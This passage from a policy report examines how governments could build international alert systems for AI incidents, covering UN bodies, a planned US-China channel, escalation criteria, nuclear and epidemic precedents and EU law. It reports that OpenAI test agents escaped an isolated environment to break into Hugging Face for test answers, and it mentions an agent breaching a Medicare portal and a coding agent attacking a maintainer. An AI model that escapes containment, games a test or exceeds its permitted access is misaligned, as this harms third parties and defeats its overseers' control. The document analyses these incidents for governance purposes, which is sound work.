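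### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council can meet much faster. The Charter requires each Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, and any UN member can bring a dangerous situation to the Council's attention. The decision to hold a meeting is procedural, so nobody can veto it. In January 2022, for example, Russia tried to stop a meeting on Ukraine, but it went ahead after ten members voted for it.

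In an AI crisis, governments could use a Security Council meeting to say what they know and to deny or admit involvement. The Council could also ask the Secretary-General to investigate, or call on the states concerned to take temporary steps, such as preserving computer logs and pausing an AI system. If the Council found a threat to the peace, it could order a state to shut down a data centre and, if that state refused, order other states to cut its network connections.

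The United States and China would very probably veto such an order against their own companies. Nine Council members could then call an emergency session of the General Assembly within 24 hours, but the Assembly could only make recommendations. The Council also has no AI specialists of its own. Its members would depend on what governments and invited experts told them, and the government under suspicion might well be the best informed.

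The Council is most likely to be useful in a crisis that the major powers all want to end, such as an attack by a criminal group or a system that nobody controls. Even then, its orders bind states, not companies, so the government where a company is based would have to make it comply.

### What four AI leaders asked for on 23 September

The Council has discussed AI several times since July 2023. The speakers at a high-level meeting on 23 September 2026 were Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

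All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, but they asked for different things, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows:

| Speaker | Request on incidents |
|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism |
| Altman | Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts can share new threats |
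| Amodei | A notification system for incidents that matter to global security, alongside common testing standards |
| Delangue | Stronger global standards for disclosing incidents, possibly with mandatory sharing of full agent traces |

In practice, Bengio's request has to be met before the others, because nobody can run a reporting system without agreeing what to report. States have found it hard to reach such agreement. In the earlier cyber talks, some governments proposed a shared glossary of technical terms, and others opposed it as slow and unlikely to succeed. The governments settled for letting each state publish its own views.

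Altman's version would include the most people. Hospitals and power companies would hear about a threat directly, which would save time, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Amodei's would cover fewer events and would probably be easier for governments to accept, but it doesn't specify who decides whether an incident matters to global security.

Delangue's proposal, the most demanding, calls for agent traces, which record each step that an AI agent took. Delangue had a recent reason to want them, because an autonomous agent was involved in a cyber attack on Hugging Face in July. A full trace would help investigators far more than a short notice. It could also contain private data or teach other attackers how to repeat the attack, so someone would have to control who sees it.

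Companies could start sharing much of this information without a UN agreement. The best argument for a common rule is that companies that report their failures look worse than competitors that hide them. This supports a legal duty more than a voluntary channel, but only Delangue suggested making any kind of sharing mandatory.

On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Guterres told members that they had a special duty to stop competition over new technology from destabilising peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He warned against building AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, and said that the countries with the most advanced AI carry the greatest responsibility. He proposed mainly preventive measures: common baselines for frontier AI, shared ways to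 verify risks, and the risk management framework he had put forward in Bridgetown the day before. These would not give a government a quicker way to report a crisis.

### The planned channel between the United States and China

The channel that could matter most is outside the UN, between the United States and China. The White House announced it late on 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence (SI)", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

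China's State Council published almost the same text the next day but wrote "AI" throughout (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House had said both sides agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The difference probably has no practical effect as long as both mean AI in general. It would matter if American officials later read "super intelligence" in its usual sense of AI that far exceeds human abilities, because many serious incidents involve much weaker systems.

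The United States and China already have emergency lines, but their record is poor. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001. A separate military line, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China did not use it during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States.

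These failures were largely political. In each case China's leaders were angry or wanted time to decide on a position, and a better telephone would not have changed that. Karson and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run an AI channel and use it regularly for routine exchanges, so that a call does not automatically signal a crisis. They would limit the channel to shared dangers, such as malfunctions, theft by criminals or loss of control, and exclude clearly hostile acts by either state. This is sensible, but in the first hours of an attack neither government may know which kind of incident it faces. Officials would therefore have to be willing to use the channel before they knew who was to blame.

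### The state of the channel after the November talks

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the planned US-China AI channel as a way to give rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, the governments were still developing it and also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen later that month, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

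As of 5 December 2026, at least three basic matters have no public answer.

Neither the United States nor China has said which incidents it would report. *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that the two sides disagree over who decides that something is a serious threat to national security, and that China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. The commentary is a weak source for what happened in private talks, but the disagreement is plausible. Each government would like early warning of the other's accidents but has reasons to hide its own, because they may reveal what its best models can do.

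**Operators.** Bessent has led for the United States, but the Treasury is unlikely to run a technical emergency line. Huxiu notes that no Chinese agency had publicly taken on the job by late September. For the United States, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models under agreements with the main American developers. The State Department already hosts the US end of a similar arrangement for nuclear risks. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. If the governments chose these agencies, each end would have diplomats and people who understand the models.

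Neither side has promised to answer within a set time, or even to staff the channel around the clock. A channel that is unstaffed at night would fail about as badly as one that requires two days' notice.

The agreement has some value, though critics could fairly call it an announcement rather than a channel. Officials on both sides now have their leaders' permission to work out the details, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

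### The Chinese ship

A recent near miss shows why a crisis channel might be needed and what it could not do. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the intelligence was false and that someone had used AI to produce it. American forces had prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Huxiu's summary of the CNN article adds that a senior analyst rechecked the intelligence and the military called off the operation at the last moment.

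An incident channel would probably not have prevented this. The officers thought the intelligence was sound, so they did not know they had an AI incident. They would also have been unlikely to warn Beijing before boarding a ship they suspected of carrying nuclear parts. A careful human check stopped the operation, and better checks inside armed forces are the more direct remedy. If troops had gone aboard, the channel would have been valuable because American officials could have admitted the error within hours, before China decided how to respond. A channel run by civilian agencies would need a quick connection to the military on both sides to make that possible.

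Huxiu's commentator points out that CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before American and Chinese negotiators met, and suggests that the story led to the channel. Neither government has made that connection. The two countries had announced an AI dialogue after a summit in Beijing, months before the story appeared, so the timing is weak evidence.

### How the channels compare

| Channel | Members | Speed | Technical expertise | Contact with AI companies |
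|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN contact directory | More than 100 states | Tests allow 24 hours for a reply; no binding deadline in a real incident | Cyber response staff, whose knowledge of AI varies | None listed |
| Global Mechanism | All 193 UN members | Two regular weeks of meetings a year | Diplomats, with some outside experts | Companies can apply to attend plenaries, but a state can object |
| Security Council | 15 states | Can meet within hours, but a veto can block action | None of its own | By invitation |
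| Defense Telephone Link | United States and China | 48 hours' notice for a call | No AI specialists | None |
| US–China AI channel (planned) | United States and China | Not public | Depends on the operators | Not public; CAISI could provide it on the American side |

The planned US–China channel could connect the people who know most about frontier models, but it leaves out every other country that an incident might affect. The directory is open to all of those countries, but most of its contacts probably have little experience with such models. Washington and Beijing could partly remedy this by agreeing to pass warnings from their channel to the directory when other countries are in danger. This would require very little, and neither would have to give the UN control over what it shares.

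Contact with companies is the most serious gap. The developer will often be the first to learn that someone has stolen or misused its model, and may be the only one able to shut the model down. Today the developer would most likely call its own government, which would decide whom else to tell. Response teams in different countries exchange warnings informally, and in a fast-moving attack this would probably be quicker than any channel in the table. It works best for countries with well-connected teams, which few low-income countries have.

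## What would an international alert system for AI need?

An international alert system for AI would need nine parts, from an agreed definition of an incident to a review afterwards. Governments have already built most of these parts for nuclear accidents and epidemics. Those systems have failed mainly when a country reported late or denied that it had to report. AI adds a difficulty because a company will often be the first to know about an incident, while treaties place duties on states.

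### The nine parts

1. A definition of an incident. The OECD found that existing definitions differ on whether near misses qualify and whether harm must already have occurred, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

2. A threshold for international notice. Most incidents concern one company or one country. Other governments need to hear about those that could spread to them, or that reveal a fault in a system they also use.

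3. A severity scale, so that officials who receive several notices at once can deal with the worst first.

4. A duty to report. A treaty would bind governments, so each government would need a law at home that makes companies report to it. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed laws of their own.

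5. A deadline. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect at the start of 2027, allow 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.

6. Authenticated channels. After one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report. Officials can easily miss such a message or take it for a hoax. Both sides need a way to confirm who is writing, such as a digital signature or a call back to a number they exchanged in advance. The UN's contact directory could supply the numbers for governments.

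7. A coordinator, with staff on duty day and night, to check reports, ask for missing facts and pass warnings on.

8. Public communication. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers around the world and demanded a ransom. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough, according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study from the London policy institute Chatham House.

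9. A review afterwards. Aviation investigators examine near misses as well as crashes, and their purpose is to prevent the next accident, not to assign blame.

### Eight criteria for escalating an incident

The threshold is probably the hardest of these parts to design. If it is too high, warnings arrive after the damage, and if it is too low, officials stop reading them. Gomez and colleagues proposed a way of setting it and tried it on real incidents. They started from 27 considerations in the rules for health, finance, cyber security, nuclear safety and AI, and reduced them to eight criteria. An official would work through them in order:

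1. **AI causation.** Did AI help cause the incident, and how sure are we?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude this area, as many exclude military AI?
3. **Immediate dangers.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
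5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility.** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

The official chooses one of three outcomes for each case. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international action is needed. Any of the immediate dangers leads straight to "escalate", even if nobody has been hurt yet. Other incidents escalate only if the harm is severe and has spread across borders. A near miss normally leads to an alert. If AI played no part, or the rules exclude the area, the official discards the case at the start.

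Gomez and colleagues then ran ten documented incidents through the criteria:

- They escalated five: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, a flood of sexual deepfakes from the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a group of Russian influence campaigns, and a network of websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data.
- Two led to alerts. One was an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
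- They discarded three: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. But the test was small and was run by the people who designed the criteria, who accept that others might judge the same cases differently. They also treated the deepfakes and the psychological harm inconsistently, escalating both for severity while reporting that neither reached level 4 in any category of harm.

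The ricin case is more worrying. The framework discarded the report because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but such confirmation will often be missing in the first days of a real emergency. A fourth outcome, "hold and investigate", would be safer than discarding the report.

### Harms that existing rules miss

Gomez and colleagues used the test to look for gaps in current law, mainly in California and the EU. The most serious is that most reporting duties begin only once harm has occurred. A developer may see someone copy a model's weights, or see the model help a user with a weapon, but any deaths would happen later, where the developer could not see them. The developer would know about the danger but not whether the law required a report.

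Rules also tend to assess each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might count as moderate harm, but the total harm was plainly severe. The EU's rules for financial companies address this problem by requiring them to add up computer failures that share a cause. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argued that draft EU guidance on AI incidents assumes one system fails on one occasion, and overlooks harm that builds up as several systems interact.

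Thresholds can be too vague or too high. A developer has no practical test for "serious harm to a person's health". California's law is precise, but Gomez and colleagues note that one of its thresholds is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused 10,000 people real distress could fall well below that.

Some harms have no clear start or end, so they never form a distinct incident. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for serious mental health problems. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harms as banks monitor fraud, by measuring the normal rate and raising an alarm when it rises abnormally. This is a good idea, but it needs shared definitions and continuous data, most of which belongs to the companies. Regular published statistics would suit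 these slow harms better than an emergency alert line.

### Nuclear accidents and the 1986 convention

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after staff at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away detected radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect a month later.

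When an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, the state where it happened judges whether the material may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. If so, it must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries at risk. It first gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then adds the likely cause, the weather and its measurements as they become available. Each party names a contact who can respond at any hour. Governments set no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify, and they made notice of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

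A radioactive release in 2017 showed the weakness of letting a state decide whether to report an accident. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, but no country reported an accident. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues traced the release to the southern Urals, most likely to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility. The amounts over Europe were too small to endanger health, so even if Mayak was the source, Russian officials could argue that they had no duty to tell anyone.

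Governments rate nuclear accidents on a separate seven-level scale, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Ratings can take time to settle. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 in March 2011 and raised it to 7, the highest level, a month later. A first notice about an AI incident should therefore not have to wait for a severity score.

Other countries can also check compliance with the convention by measuring radiation themselves, so a government that hides a large release will probably get caught. An AI alert system would lack this check, because a thief can copy an AI model without leaving anything for a neighbouring country to detect.

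### Epidemics and the 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations are binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO), and they apply to nearly every country. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. The main trigger is a set of four questions that national officials ask about an outbreak or similar event:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
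- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, regardless of the answers. Gomez and colleagues modelled their list of immediate dangers on this rule. Officials have up to 48 hours to assess an event, and the 24 hours start when they finish. A notice can therefore be on time even if it arrives three days after the national government receives the first report.

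The country decides whether to notify the WHO, but the WHO may also follow up reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. When it does, the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare an international emergency. This division of powers is the regulations' main improvement on the nuclear convention.

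The WHO's alert system did not prevent the failures of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website. They asked China for details the next day and received an answer on 3 January. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after the expert committee split on the question. Many governments then did little until March, losing much of the time the alert had gained.

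Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government reported it. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. This showed officials that honest reporting could hurt their country's economy.

Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 except in countries that had rejected them, such as the United States. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm, and each country must name an authority to carry out the rules. The amendments neither shorten the 24-hour limit nor penalise late notice, so they do little to prevent delays like those of 2019.

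### Why rules tend to follow disasters

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments will probably not agree on binding international rules for AI until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They studied the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry, COVID-19 and, more briefly, Chernobyl. In their view, whether a crisis leads to lasting rules depends on how people frame it, whether someone has the accepted authority to act, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main players' interests align.

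The financial crisis met these conditions best. Every large economy suffered at once, officials understood how the panic was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. Governments tightened the rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. Poorer countries had little say in these reforms, even though the crisis had hurt them too.

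The WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. It led Britain to centralise its response to cyber emergencies, but it changed little internationally because no institution was responsible for dealing with such attacks. According to the study's summary, the attack helped clarify which targets are off limits in cyberspace. This overstates the attack's role, since government experts at the UN had already agreed in 2015 that states should not damage critical infrastructure.

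The choice of cases limits what the study can prove. Most are crises that led to large responses, which makes crises seem more likely to prompt such responses than they are. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, for example, did not lead to a notification treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues' more practical claim, that preparing before a crisis makes a good response more likely, has stronger support. The IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in January 1985. After Chernobyl, negotiators used them as a basis for the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which they drafted in about four weeks. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar preparation for AI, including drafting treaty texts in advance, giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and building channels between experts. Governments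 could start with a notice template and a list of immediate dangers, which would both be useful even if no disaster came.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A recent attack suggests how such a system might perform. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but without being told to, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

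Roughly 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which summarises an investigation by METR. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models.

The dates below come mainly from Hugging Face's disclosure and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The last column assumes an alert system that requires a first notice within 24 hours and has a coordinator who can question developers.

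| Date in 2026 | What happened | With an alert system |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents messaging one another and reaching the internet without permission | A near-miss report, if the team had recognised the danger |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened an internal security incident after an outage, made repairs and resumed testing | Probably nothing, since staff did not yet understand what the agents had done |
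| About 9–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing until somebody noticed |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the attack, told law enforcement and published a notice, without knowing whose model was responsible | A warning to other countries within a day of detection, and a request that developers check their own systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face | A notice from OpenAI to the US government by 21 July |
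| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Confirmation to other governments |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation | The same reviews, with a copy for the coordinator |

Whether the attack met the criteria for escalation depends on what counts as losing control. AI clearly caused the attack, and it was not military. No one was hurt, the stolen data was limited, and the two companies contained the attack themselves, so its severity would not have justified escalation. It was certainly a near miss, which is enough for an alert. It should have been escalated at once if agents that leave a closed test and break into another company count as outside their developer's control, which seems reasonable. But on 16 July nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the agents were outside its control,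 because a criminal might have been directing them.

The attack would also have counted as part of a pattern. Fischer and Presta describe the Medicare breach. They also describe an outside laboratory's test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies, and Anthropic's report on similar accidents of its own. An official who assessed these incidents together would have had good reason to escalate them even if each one had done little damage.

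Under the nuclear convention's approach, the US government would have decided whether the danger to other countries was large enough to report, and might well have kept quiet. The health regulations' approach would have required it to give notice, because the answer to two of the four questions was yes. The attack was highly unusual, and agents with internet access could clearly have moved on to targets abroad.

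American state laws probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three require kinds of actual harm that did not occur. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute almost every term in that definition. OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, but most other governments probably learned about it from the news.

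An alert system would mainly have helped by connecting the victim and the developer sooner. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder. If a coordinator had asked every leading developer on 15 or 16 July to look for matching activity, OpenAI might have found the link several days sooner. That would have been valuable because the agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network and gained full control of one of its research clusters on 19 July.

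An international system like this would receive only what companies notice and understand, so it could not have fixed the failure in May. People at OpenAI saw the warning signs, but the significance of those signs did not reach the managers who led the response in July.

### False alarms

Dangerous incidents are rare, so even careful officials will raise many false alarms. Suppose a coordinator receives 1,000 notices a year, ten of which describe real international dangers. If its staff recognised nine of the ten but wrongly escalated 5% of the others, ministers would hear about nine real dangers and about 50 false ones, and would soon stop taking its calls.

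Most notices should go only to technical staff, who would spend an hour checking logs if the alarm were false. A second team should confirm a case before anyone alerts a minister, except for a short list of immediate dangers. The system also needs a quick way to withdraw a warning. In January 2018 officials in Hawaii mistakenly warned the public of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

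### Secrecy

Companies want to protect trade secrets, and a detailed report could also help rival governments or other attackers. But a useful first notice can be short, covering only the kind of danger, whether it is continuing, and what others should check. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice while the company is still dealing with the problem and a fuller report afterwards, with clear rules on confidentiality. For less urgent reports, companies could combine and anonymise their information.

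Too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of an alert system. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even with people who could act on it. But governments will almost certainly insist on exempting military AI from any reporting requirement, as they did with nuclear weapons. Negotiators could probably get no more than a clause on voluntary reporting.

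### The incentive to hide incidents

A company that reports an incident looks worse than its silent competitors and risks lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's three intrusions, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

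Legal protection for those who report incidents would help. The European Commission tells companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The protection should cover only the report, not the conduct behind it, or a negligent company could escape responsibility by reporting the incident. Because saying nothing could otherwise still be the safest choice, the protection works better alongside a penalty for late notice.

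Governments have similar reasons to stay silent, and no international body could probably fine the United States or China. But governments could let the coordinator follow up reports from other sources, as the WHO can. Victims, independent researchers and employees of AI companies could warn the coordinator directly, and the government concerned would have to reply within a day. Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did, so a system that accepted reports only from developers or their governments would have started several days late.

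## What have regional organisations done about AI?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office of the European Union (EU), a regulator that can inspect and fine the company. No other regional organisation has a similar regulator. The Council of Europe has a treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. The African Union, ASEAN and the Latin American and Caribbean bodies have produced strategies, guides and declarations, which are not binding on governments or companies.

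### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without any national parliament having to pass it. It also covers companies elsewhere that sell AI systems in the EU. EU lawmakers sorted AI into groups with different duties:

- **Banned practices**, such as social scoring.
- **High-risk systems**, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.
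- **Systems with transparency duties**, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine.
- **General-purpose models**, whose developers must document them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also test and secure them and report serious incidents.

Fines for using a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most other violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%.

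The EU postponed part of the Act in 2026, through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT (2026). The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
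| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual images of children and of people who have not consented; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

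Lawmakers' main reasons for the delay were that many member states had been slow to set up their authorities and that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without standards, it has to work out what a phrase like "appropriate" human oversight means. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

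The delay also exempts more systems, because the high-risk rules will not cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Critics attacked the changes from both sides. More than 100 civil society groups had opposed the wider package of digital reforms in November 2025 as a rollback of rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay its requirements. She is largely right about the high-risk duties, most of which remain. But the new bans and the AI Office's new powers are substantial.

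The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It supervises ChatGPT, for instance, while a national authority supervises a bank's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. Officials can enter a company's premises only within the EU, so they could visit an American developer's office in Dublin but not its laboratory in California. They can also copy a company's records and order it to give them access to its systems. If it refuses to cooperate, they can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

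### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The Act contains two separate reporting duties, and the delay affects only one of them.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, September 2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. But the amendment postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so this duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

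Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a reporting form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025). Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice promise a first report within two days of learning about a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

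This is the closest any region has come to a working alert system for frontier AI, and the Hugging Face report shows that companies use it. But it serves the EU first, and the Act does not require the AI Office to warn governments elsewhere.

It is too early to judge the AI Act by its cases, because fines for model developers became possible only in August 2026. After the chatbot Grok produced many sexual deepfakes, the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. Lawmakers then added the ban on systems that make such images to the AI Act. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system for making these images, or one that could foreseeably produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards.

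### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on AI covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and will bind the states that ratify it. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

The convention published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights. For other companies, a party only has to "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

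The softer rule for companies was controversial from the start. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the convention does not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces the treatment of public authorities and private actors to the convention's origin as a negotiated international treaty. The compromise probably helped bring in the United States, which signed on the first day, but it also lets a party meet its obligations on private companies with fairly weak measures.

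As of late October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

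The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not apply until 1 April 2027.

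That is unlikely. None of the EU's member states has signed separately, so the three ratifications will most likely have to come from the 15 other European signatories, such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but gave officials until the end of 2026 just to prepare a draft law for consultation.

Eleven states outside Europe helped draft the convention and may sign it at any time. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Any other non-European state must wait until the convention is in force and then needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. No African or Southeast Asian state took part in the drafting, so countries such as Kenya and Indonesia cannot join yet.

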